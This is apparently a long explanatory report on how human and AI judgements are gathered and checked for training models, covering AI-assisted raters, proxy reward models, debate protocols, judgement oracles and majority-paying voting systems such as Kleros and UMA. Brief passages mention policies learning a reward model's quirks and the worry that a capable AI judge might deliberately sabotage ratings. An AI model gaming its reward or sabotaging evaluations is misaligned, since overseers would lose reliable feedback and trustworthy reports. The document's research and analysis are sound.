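The AI can also help the person judging. Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

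Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the AI was wrong, seeing the same information made people significantly less accurate than those working alone. Showing people quotations and search results raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. Another group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the arguments were so long that people ignored them.

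The researchers then collected enough judgements with quotations for a majority vote and combined them with routing. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people could take part in more than one experiment. In a later round, individual raters working without help were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%, and routing with practised raters reached 90.3%. By then quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new raters can therefore start to lower accuracy within a few rounds, so a team should keep comparing its raters with a group that works without it.

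Assistants that point out flaws can have the same problem. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Raters also differ in how much they trust an assistant. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, although over half of the participants didn't answer the survey about their views. A team can measure this trust by planting errors in the assistant's output. The share of planted errors that a rater accepts shows how much of the apparent agreement is copying. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos alone and then again with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed up to three of the AI's ten scores for each video by at least two points. The experts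 knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

### Correcting a proxy with scarce expert feedback

Some answers take an expert so long to judge that a team can afford only a few thousand judgements. The team can then train against a cheaper *proxy* reward model and keep using the expert to correct it. In the version that worked best for Ye and Benton, the steps are:

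1. The expert reviews answers from the starting policy, writing a detailed critique and a score for each.
2. The team trains the proxy to produce similar critiques and scores.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert reviews fresh answers from the changed policy, the team retrains the proxy on those reviews, and the policy continues training.

In the fresh reviews, the expert can explain what is wrong with answers that the proxy has begun to score too highly.

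Ye and Benton, of the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Each task used a stronger Claude model in place of a human expert, Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. Each policy was also the starting point for its own proxy.

The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised its score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of that improvement each cheaper method recovered:

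$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert training} - \text{starting score}}$$

| Proxy reward model | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric revised after expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on smaller sets of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
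| Retrained on larger sets of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the proxy's instructions saved the most expert time but soon stopped helping, and for the research plans it did no better than leaving the instructions alone. Retraining the proxy worked much better, mainly because of the expert's written criticism. A proxy that learned only from the expert's scores went wrong within 200 steps of every update, even with as many reviews as the version that used the most. A proxy that learned from the criticism alone did as well as one that learned from both.

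Written reasons did badly in the NVIDIA experiment, but they were short and came from many people. For each of Ye and Benton's tasks, one Claude model wrote all the critiques. Long, consistent explanations are probably much easier for a small model to imitate, so a team of human experts would have to agree on what to write before it could expect similar savings.

The savings would be large if they carried over to human experts. Training directly on the story expert took roughly 150,000 reviews. At 15 minutes per review and $111 an hour, that many human reviews would cost about $4.2 million. One-twentieth as many would cost about $210,000.

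Ye and Benton also tried to predict when a proxy would be useful. If $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is how far the proxy scores an answer above the average for its prompt, then a small training step changes the expert's average score by roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. The policy should therefore improve as long as the proxy and the expert tend to prefer the same answers to a prompt. In practice the expert's score sometimes fell even when they did. The agreement also declined during training, and measuring it properly took around a thousand expert reviews. Choosing the answers that seemed most informative for the expert to review was no better than choosing at random.

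The method can't correct the expert's mistakes, since the expert's score defines success. Recovering 100% of the gap for the stories means that Claude rated them as highly as those from direct training, but human readers might not. The lighter versions also became unstable late in training. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between written criticism and scores alone.

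### How much training still depends on people

AI developers use human preferences, AI feedback and automatically checked rewards, but the proportions are much harder to establish. In 2025 Jain and colleagues described people training and evaluating the AI raters. Coyne calls AI feedback a major new trend, and Ye and Benton treat checked rewards as an established method for mathematics and code. None of these accounts gives a percentage or supports one for any model released in 2026. Each major lab's yearly spending on human-made data, estimated at $1 billion, doesn't show the proportions either.

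The percentage of judgements made by people could mislead even if a lab published it. Suppose 10,000 human comparisons train a reward model that scores a million responses. People make about 1% of the judgements but influence every score. If an AI judge labels a million pairs using principles that five employees wrote, people make none of the judgements, but those five still have a great deal of influence. A useful disclosure would give the number of human judgements, who made them, and which stages of training used them.

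The case for needing fewer human raters is strongest on questions of fact. DeepMind's AI judge was already more accurate than a majority of crowd workers in 2025, and it could check any number of sentences. Jain and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. As models improve, ordinary raters will probably add something on a smaller share of items. The raters in the DeepMind study also improved with practice, but people can't keep improving as fast as models do.

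Jain and colleagues nonetheless expect people to remain necessary, partly because AI ability is uneven. A model that judges better than people on average may still have weaknesses they don't share, so it would be harder for a policy to fool both than to fool either one. They also worry that a capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against it.

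Their most debated reason concerns values. People are, they argue, by definition more accurate than an AI about what people prefer, and an AI can't work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. One critic replied that an AI could learn to predict what a committee of people would say, and that if the predictions were accurate, there would be no need to convene the committee. The researchers answered that someone would still have to check the predictions, and that people's values change. This answer seems right, but it supports a smaller role for human raters than they have had. Checking an AI judge takes a few hundred careful human judgements at regular intervals, whereas training a reward model the usual way takes tens of thousands.

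### Sampura Research

Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit, to continue this work with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is supporting it with about $11 million. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, Sampura has received $6.5 million of this, and $4.2 million is pledged. An earlier DeepMind study had found that hybrid judges did only modestly better than AI alone, which discouraged some of Jain's colleagues, but he thought they had barely begun to explore the idea.

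Sampura plans to focus first on building better judges, whether human, AI or a combination. A public leaderboard will compare them to show where human input is most valuable. Sampura hopes its judges will later be used to train, evaluate and monitor frontier models. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may prove to be the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume so from the start.

A reader of Sampura's announcement objected that some of the leaderboard's planned subjects have no correct answers to score judges against. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a reply shows cultural bias or encourages too much dependence on an AI companion, so a judge could score well by agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key. For such items, the leaderboard could publish how people's verdicts were divided and reward judges for predicting the split.

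The same reader pointed out that a fixed measure can be gamed. If developers keep adjusting their judges to score higher on the leaderboard, the judges may learn its quirks, much as a policy learns the quirks of a reward model. Keeping the test items secret and replacing them regularly would slow this, but each new set would need more expert labels. Those labels will also become harder to get if, as Jain and colleagues expect, experts eventually struggle to tell whether their own ratings are better than an AI's.

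Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, objects to general benchmarks altogether. She contrasts them with drug testing, where regulators approve a medicine for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. On that view, a judge's average score would be little help in deciding whether to trust it with medical advice. Sampura could partly meet the objection by reporting results separately for each use, though a judge would then need enough test items for each one.

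## What a general-purpose human judgement oracle would have to do

Computer scientists assume that an oracle answers each question in a single step. They sometimes imagine one for a problem that no computer can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and count how many questions a method needs to ask it. Researchers who study learning from people similarly treat human judgement as a black box, count every answer equally, and work out how few answers would be enough.

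### Human judgement as a black box

A *comparison oracle* takes two options and returns the better one. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) describes three versions. An exact oracle is never wrong. A bounded-error oracle is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the options are in quality. A smooth oracle is right more often when the options are further apart, and is close to chance when they are nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry model describes a smooth oracle.

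In all three versions, swapping the two options exactly reverses the answer, and any randomness is independent from one comparison to the next. Real raters can violate both assumptions, for instance by favouring whichever response they read last.

Asking again and taking the majority is useful because each answer has fresh randomness. If two responses differ by 1 in Bradley-Terry score, each answer is right 73% of the time, and a majority of 11 answers is right about 95% of the time. With a difference of only 0.1, each answer is right 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 answers to reach 95%. *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (2018) notes that some systems have only one person to ask, and that some questions are hard even for experts.

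Asking more accurate people doesn't help when they want different things, because their choices may not show who has more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example. Chen and colleagues prove that exact and bounded-error oracles can therefore fail to show whether even a small change is better or worse on average, however many comparisons they make. Smooth oracles can show this if everyone responds to the size of a difference in the same way. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) questions the assumption behind all three kinds of oracle that preferences come from an underlying score.

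*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to check work that is too long for anyone to read. Model A writes out every step of its argument. Model B flags a step as wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, a fixed number of questions would be enough for an argument of any length. For example, people might check a long contract by reading only a few sentences.

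People don't always give the same answer, so the researchers also describe a version in which each answer is an independent random draw. In their example, model A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because the study's method is flawed. A predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If model B objects, human raters judge the question, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

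A's prediction counts as "close enough" only if its error is very small. How many answers the judge needs depends on $K$, a limit on how much the final conclusion can change when people's answers shift slightly. Even with $K = 1$, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in A's prediction. The protocol as printed then takes about 20 million answers to one disputed question. This figure is only a rough guide, because a computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, which the researchers advise trusting over the printed ones. But ordinary sampling theory also requires about 260,000 answers to measure a share near 75% that precisely. The required number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is far too large for a real panel.

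The theory also assumes that both models can predict human answers, so only the judge's questions take people's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people get some of the questions wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover shared mistakes like overlooking the aspirin in the ibuprofen example.

The follow-up paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of information that the judge has to read. For a computation with a million elementary steps, about 23 bits are enough, 20 to locate the disputed step and 3 to check it. A person deciding whether a study is flawed has to read much more than that, so the result is a better guide to how slowly the reading grows with the length of the computation than to how much reading a real judgement would take.

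| Oracle | Consistency | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Always right | No random errors | Number of comparisons |
| Bounded-error comparison | Right more than half the time on every pair | Fresh randomness each time | Number of comparisons |
| Smooth comparison | More reliable on clearer pairs | Fresh randomness each time | Number of comparisons |
| Debate judge, 2023 random version | Fixed chance of "yes" to each question | Each answer is a separate draw | Number of questions to people |
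| Debate judge, 2026 main version | Same evidence, same verdict | Not needed | Bits the judge reads |

### The specification

A practical service would have to approximate these properties with real people. Each query would need at least the following fields.

| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Question and context | Everything a stranger needs in order to answer |
| Population | Whose judgement counts, and how the service finds those people |
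| Rubric | What "better" means, with a version number |
| Number of answers | How many people judge separately |
| Form of result | A verdict, the share on each side, written reasons, or all three |
| Time limit | Minutes per person, and a deadline for the whole query |
| Price | Pay per answer, plus the service's fee |
| Audit trail | What the service records, and who may see it |
| Appeal | Who may object, on what grounds, and who judges again |

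The question and the time limit depend on each other. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* models a person as a function that receives a short task and has 15 minutes to return an answer. A single call to this function can solve only problems that a person can solve in 15 minutes. For longer problems, each worker can leave notes for the next, or split the problem into smaller questions for other people. Ought points out that adding steps makes it more likely that one will fail. If an answer depends on 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%.

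The asker also has to name a population, because "people" is too vague. Prolific's *HUMAINE* describes an evaluation with over 20,000 participants across 22 demographic groups. If the groups were equal in size and didn't overlap, each would have about 900 people, enough to measure the share of the group that supports an answer to within about 3 percentage points. A question about drug safety needs fewer but better qualified people.

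The rubric and the form of the result should suit the purpose. If the asker only wants to know which of two answers is better, a comparison is the sensible default, since it took the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues less than half as long as scoring with a rubric. In the caffeine example, the result should include the share of people on each side, since a verdict of "flawed" alone wouldn't show whether three-quarters of people agreed.

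Recruitment may not be the slowest part. Prolific advertises that developers can recruit participants "in minutes", but a panel of cardiologists would take longer to recruit and would still need time to think. The price should therefore cover the full time limit, so that people don't lose money by checking a suspicious claim.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) offers a useful model for the audit trail, although its system is designed for AI agents that review a shared knowledge base. Each reviewer has to attach a reason from a fixed list, such as "inaccurate" or "unsourced", and nobody sees the other votes until voting closes, which protects independence during the vote. Publishing individual votes afterwards makes them easier to audit but exposes reviewers to pressure and retaliation. One compromise is to publish the reasons under anonymous IDs and let an auditor see who gave them.

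An appeal should require a specific ground, such as missing context, a factual mistake or a judge with a conflict of interest. If disliking the result were enough, whoever could afford the most appeals would eventually get the verdict they wanted. A new panel should judge the case without seeing the first verdict, and the service should publish both results.

### GrandJury

The closest published specification for such an oracle is GrandJury, a 2025 protocol for evaluating AI output when there is no single correct answer. It combines judgements from several people, makes the rubric for each task public, keeps votes traceable and gives older votes less weight.

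The last feature, *time-decayed aggregation*, is meant for standards that change. Suppose each vote loses half its weight every six months. A year ago, 8 of 10 people approved of an answer, and this month 2 of 5 did. The old votes now count a quarter each, so the approval rate is (2 + 2) / (2.5 + 5), or 53%, compared with 67% if all 15 votes counted equally. Time decay makes sense for advertising copy or current medical guidance, but for a question whose answer doesn't change, it discounts votes that are still good evidence.

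GrandJury is now the software for a platform called HumanJudge. According to HumanJudge's *grandjury*, a guide to the software, a developer submits a prompt and a response, and reviewers pass or flag the response and write feedback. The developer can then download each vote with its time, the voter's name, the verdict and the reason. Anyone can read the public benchmark results.

This covers several fields of the specification well, especially the reasons and the record of votes. But the guide doesn't specify a population for each question, a time limit, a price per answer or a way to appeal. Results appear after a response gets one vote, so a 100% pass rate may reflect one person's opinion. HumanJudge promises reviewers anonymity by default in one part of the guide and describes their identity as public in another. The time-decayed score comes from GrandJury's own server and requires a key,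 so an outsider who has the votes may not be able to reproduce it.

GrandJury has had little testing. The 2025 proposal came with working code and a public collection of model outputs, which illustrate the method but don't test it. HumanJudge advertises benchmarks in areas such as marketing, healthcare and code review, with more than 58 commercial models to compare against. The guide doesn't report whether its scores match expert verdicts, or whether a second group of reviewers would agree with the first. GrandJury is a useful list of features to copy, but it provides no evidence yet that they produce better judgements.

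### One query from start to finish

Suppose a lab's raters disagree about the two ibuprofen answers, and the lab sends the pair to an oracle. The context is the user's message, both answers and a note that nothing else is known about the user. The population is general practitioners in the UK. Under the rubric, they judge which answer is less likely to lead to serious harm, and then whether each one would be acceptable to send.

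The lab asks for five answers within two days and allows each doctor ten minutes. At $180 an hour, the middle of the range that Mercor advertises for doctors, the doctors earn $30 per answer, or $150 in total. If doctors receive 73 cents of every dollar the lab pays, as in the earlier estimate for Mercor's workers, the query costs the lab about $205.

The service shows the answers in random order and hides the votes until all five are in.

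| Doctor | Safer answer | A acceptable? | B acceptable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No | No | B suggests aspirin, but A should mention bleeding |
| 2 | A | Yes | No | Aspirin could make a bleed worse |
| 3 | A | No | No | Both need changes, but B's mistake is more dangerous |
| 4 | B | No | No | With answer A, a user who is bleeding may not get help in time |
| 5 | A | Yes | No | A stops the ibuprofen and suggests a safer painkiller |

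The service publishes the verdict that A is safer, by four votes to one, and that most of the panel would send neither answer. It also publishes the reasons. Nobody appeals in the two weeks allowed, so the lab stores this record:

```
pair:         ibuprofen-017
preferred:    A
votes:        A 4, B 1
acceptable:   A 2 of 5, B 0 of 5
population:   UK general practitioners
rubric:       serious-harm, version 1
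raters:       r102, r215, r338, r571, r604
reasons:      stored with each vote
status:       final, no appeal
```

The "acceptable" line tells the lab not to use answer A as a demonstration, and doctor 4's reason tells it what to add.

The vote count should be corrected before it is used in training, because four votes out of five is compatible with anything from 28% to 99% of all such doctors preferring A. A simple correction adds one imaginary vote to each side, which gives A five votes out of seven, or 71%. The reward model would then be trained toward a score gap of 0.92 on this pair, compared with 1.39 for an uncorrected 80%.

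### How this differs from RLHF data collection

| | RLHF data collection | Human judgement oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One developer's task | Any question of judgement |
| Criteria | Private instructions, which the developer can change | Stable public criteria, with numbered versions |
| People | Raters whom the developer or vendor selects | A population that the asker names in public |
| Quantity | Training sets of many thousands of comparisons | Single answers |
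| Result | A confidential label | A published verdict with votes and reasons |
| Mistakes | The developer corrects or drops them privately | People can appeal, and both verdicts stay on record |
| Wages per item in the worked examples | About $28 for three raters at $111 an hour | $150 for five doctors |

The differences in quantity and price rule out the largest job. At $150 each, 10,000 comparisons would cost $1.5 million in wages, and Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost over $200 million. The oracle would also have to supply new comparisons as the model changes. It could judge fresh responses every week, but only by processing them in bulk and skipping the two weeks for appeals, which would make it much like an ordinary vendor.

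Chen and colleagues show why many human answers would still be needed even if each one were cheaper. They study how to estimate which small changes to a system would improve it, using only smooth comparisons. Doubling the number of adjustable settings quadruples the comparisons needed, and halving the permitted error multiplies them by 8 or 16, depending on how smoothly quality changes. They prove that no method limited to comparisons can improve on these rates. A reward model needs fewer comparisons because it also takes the responses as input and can apply what it learned from one pair to another. An oracle could supply some of the reward model's training data but couldn't replace the model.

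### Jobs an oracle could do

**Gold items.** An oracle could supply harder test items than the obvious ones most teams use, along with evidence that suitable people agree on the answers. Five matching votes aren't enough evidence, because a panel of five from a population split 60–40 would be unanimous about 9% of the time. A panel of 15 would almost never be unanimous. The service would also have to delay publishing each item until the lab had retired it, or raters could look up the answer.

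**Audits of reward models.** The lab draws a random sample of response pairs, has the oracle judge them, and compares the results with the reward model's scores. With 200 pairs, five ordinary raters per pair and five minutes per judgement, wages at $31 an hour would be about $2,600. The auditor needs the share of raters who preferred each response, not just the winner. If the reward model correctly predicts that 73% of people prefer A, a majority of five raters should choose A about 87% of the time. An auditor who saw only the majority verdicts would wrongly conclude that the reward model was underconfident.

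**Evaluation.** Published human verdicts are already used for evaluation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* provides 128,287 individual human votes on pairs of model answers. But prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so it is hard to check whether other people would have voted the same way on a given item. An oracle could ask several people each question. It would need a steady supply of new questions, because developers could train on the published verdicts.

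**Disputed cases.** In the NVIDIA dataset, raters' choices cancelled out on 22% of pairs. At that rate, a project with 10,000 comparisons would have 2,200 disputed pairs. Sending each one to five doctors would cost $330,000, more than the $277,500 in wages for the original judgements. It would be better to find the most common type of dispute, ask the oracle about a few clear examples and add the rulings to the raters' instructions. A ruling on whether a missing warning is worse than a dangerous recommendation could settle hundreds of comparisons.

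Some questions don't suit a public oracle, however much the lab pays. A lab can't publish a private conversation to find out which reply was better, and removing the personal details may also remove what the judges need to know. A panel could estimate how many people like each of two poems, but not which one a particular user would prefer. Judges can't review a 300-page contract in a 15-minute task unless someone first finds the passages that matter, and their verdict would then depend on that selection.

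## Getting honest judgements from an open pool of people

A service that anyone may join can't drop careless raters the way an employer can, because it may not know who its judges are or what the right answers should be. Several groups have tried to design payment rules that make honesty the most profitable choice. *Schelling-point voting* pays judges for matching the majority, while *peer prediction* scores each answer against other people's answers in subtler ways. *Distilled human judgement* gives most of the work to competing AI models and pays for the ones that best match a small number of human verdicts.

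### Paying people to match the majority

Suppose two strangers have to meet in New York tomorrow and can't talk beforehand. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go, the most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, at noon. The booth has no advantage except that each person expects the other to think of it. This kind of answer is a *focal point*, or Schelling point.

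Schelling-point voting asks people the same question separately and rewards those who give the most common answer. Its designers expect the truth to be the focal point. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, describe an online court that works this way. Kleros runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose programs can hold money and pay it out according to a verdict. In their example, Alice in France is unhappy with a website she ordered from Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, and the court decides who gets the money:

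1. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's own token, PNK, in a court for the relevant subject, such as website quality.
2. The system draws jurors at random. Someone with twice the deposit has twice the chance.
3. The jurors read the evidence and the court's policy, then submit sealed votes, which they reveal after voting closes.
4. The option with the most votes wins. The jurors who chose it share the fees and the deposits that the others lose.
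5. A party who dislikes the result can pay for an appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one.

If there are $M$ jurors, the fee per juror is $f$ and each wrong vote costs a deposit of $D$, then each juror who voted for the winner receives

$$\frac{M f + D \times \text{number of losing votes}}{\text{number of winning votes}}$$

Take a panel of three, with a fee of $10 and a deposit of $20. One juror believes that B is right but expects each of the others to have a 70% chance of voting A. If nobody appeals, her results are:

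| Votes of the other two | Chance | If she votes A | If she votes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 49% | +$10 | −$20 |
| One A, one B | 42% | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both B | 9% | −$20 | +$10 |
| Average | | +$13.60 | +$1.60 |

The juror in this example earns $12 more on average by voting against her own opinion. Lesaege and colleagues, who designed the system, prove a similar result for a planned version in which jurors rank several options. A juror who can't affect the outcome does best by ranking the options by their chance of winning.

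Appeals make this less one-sided, because the final ruling decides who gets paid in every earlier round. A lone dissenter whose view wins on appeal collects all of the first panel's fees and lost deposits, $70 in this example. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. If an appeal is certain and she can't influence its result, voting B has the higher expected payoff once she thinks the larger appeal panel has more than about a 39% chance of choosing B. Below that, she still does better by voting A.

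The deposit also has to discourage jurors from voting without reading the case. Suppose a careful juror finds the winning answer with probability $p$, at a cost in effort of $e$, and a lazy one hits on it with probability $t$. If the other jurors are careful, the court needs

$$(f+D)\big(1-(1-p)^M\big) - D - e \;>\; 0 \;>\; \frac{t}{p}(f+D)\big(1-(1-p)^M\big) - D$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = \$5$, a juror who works carefully earns $4.76 per case, and one who tosses a coin loses $1.40. But if programmers win 70% of such disputes, a juror who always votes for the programmer earns $6.04 without reading the file. An AI lab would have the same problem with comparisons in which the longer answer usually wins.

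UMA, another voting system on Ethereum, puts fewer questions to a vote but sends each one to a much larger group. Anyone who posts a bond can propose an answer, which stands unless somebody challenges it. A challenge sends the question to everyone who has staked UMA's token, and votes count in proportion to stakes. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a voter loses 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, and the voters who were right share that money. A result requires votes representing at least 5 million tokens, with 65% of all staked tokens behind the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to the next round, and the system can delete it after four such delays.

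In a comparison of the two systems, Kleros objects that UMA makes a large share of its token holders study every disputed question, while Kleros asks only a few jurors unless someone appeals. Kleros also has a formal period for submitting evidence, whereas UMA's voters mostly discuss cases in a chat group. Kleros is a competitor, and its claim that UMA's voters risk no deposit is out of date, but its point about duplicated effort is sound. If a thousand people each spend five minutes on a question, they spend about 83 hours in total.

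### Disputed rulings

UMA's best-known customer is Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Most bets settle without argument, but UMA's voters rule on the disputed ones, so Polymarket is a large public test of paying voters who side with the majority.

In March 2025, UMA's voters ruled "yes" on a Polymarket contract asking whether Ukraine would agree a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that no official agreement existed and that many users suspected a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket called the result unexpected but refused to give refunds. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, one participant used 25% of the voting power to settle the $7 million contract in a questionable way.

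Other disputes were about the wording of the question. In 2025, people argued over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* attributed the dispute to a subjective question combined with very high stakes. A year later, an interim agreement with Iran left traders disputing what a "permanent" peace deal meant (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

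The clearest example is a Polymarket bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 Bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket announced that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Two proposals to settle the bet as "no" were challenged, and the question went to a vote. A voter who thought the date of the sale should decide the outcome had to guess whether other voters would follow Polymarket's announcement. While the vote was open, traders were paying 99.8 cents for a "no" contract that would be worth a dollar if "no" won.

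Conflicts of interest arise in many disputes. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* summarises a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputed markets. About 60% of active voters were linked to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. Polymarket had already logged more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

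UMA's penalty is too small to outweigh such interests. A voter with $100,000 staked loses $100 for a wrong vote, so a $10,000 bet on the outcome matters far more. If the voter's side wins, the voter loses nothing, because the vote defines which answer was right.

None of this proves how many rulings were wrong. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports only an allegation, made in a lawsuit, that the resolution process is open to manipulation. Polymarket is meanwhile reducing its dependence on one source. Its new system, which it plans to use for new markets from November, can take answers from UMA, Chainlink (a service that supplies outside data to blockchains) and other sources (The Block, *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral*, 2026).

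### Guessing and judging

In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, a 2026 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmüller object to the whole approach. They argue that rulings by Kleros and UMA aren't arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 countries can enforce.

Part of the argument is that jurors' decisions may be inaccurate. People usually go to court because the answer isn't obvious, so jurors may have no focal point. "The fair result" isn't one either, because the parties often disagree about what is fair. Where a focal point does exist, it may be a common prejudice or misunderstanding. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller call these "phony focal points", and the payment rule rewards jurors for converging on them just as it would for converging on the truth.

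They would object even if the results were always right. An arbitrator looks for the answer with the best justification, and members of a tribunal test one another's reasons. But a juror paid to match the majority looks for the most popular answer, and sealed votes keep jurors from persuading each other during the round.

The Kleros designers had addressed some of this in 2021. Lesaege and colleagues accept that a subjective dispute may have no answer that everyone finds obvious, but they cite Schelling's finding that people choose some options more often than others. They expect jurors to earn more than they lose overall by being honest, even though jurors won't be right every time. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller reply that Kleros gives no reason why focal points should generally emerge in disputes. The designers have a better answer on deliberation, since Kleros encourages jurors to explain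 their votes, and jurors on any later appeal can read the explanations.

But appeals can make a shared mistake worse. If most of the juror pool would overlook the aspirin in the ibuprofen example, each larger panel is more likely to get the answer wrong, as the jury theorem predicts. Larger panels help only if someone points out the problem in the evidence. A juror who notices it but expects the others not to has a financial reason to keep quiet.

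The jurors' guessing matters for AI training, but whether the verdict counts as an arbitral award doesn't. If every juror reasons like the one in the table, a population split 70–30 will return a unanimous verdict, and the lab won't learn that anyone disagreed.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also pays people according to what others say, but not simply for agreeing. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. A person who chooses answer $k$ then receives

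$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \;\alpha \underbrace{\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and $y_j$ is this person's own prediction for answer $j$. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how much predictions count. The prediction score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

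Suppose 40% of people choose A and 60% choose B, though everyone predicted 25% for A and 75% for B. The information score is ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, for A and ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, for B. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose everyone knows that either 40% or 10% of people prefer A, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone who prefers A should now consider the larger figure four times as likely as the smaller, and expect 34% of people to agree. Someone who prefers B should expect only 22% to choose A. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, their expected information scores are:

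| | Says A | Says B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Person who prefers B | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Under the truth serum, each person does best by telling the truth. Paying for majority answers would instead push people who prefer A towards answering B, because they know that they are a minority in either case.

This requires strong assumptions. The group has to be large, its members must begin with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and people with the same opinion must draw the same conclusion from it. Honesty is also only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone says B and predicts that everyone will say B, they all score 0, and nobody can raise their score by changing only their own answer. Prelec proved that people score at least as high in the honest outcome as in any other, but they still have to coordinate on it.

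The same two questions can help to combine answers as well as to pay for them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many Americans wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know better expect to be outnumbered. In the ibuprofen example, suppose 30% of raters notice the aspirin and predict that 30% will choose A, while the other 70% predict 10%. The average prediction is 16%, so the method chooses A even though 70% of people voted for B. But the method works only if better-informed people know that others will miss the point, and it could also promote a conspiracy theory that has more believers than people predicted.

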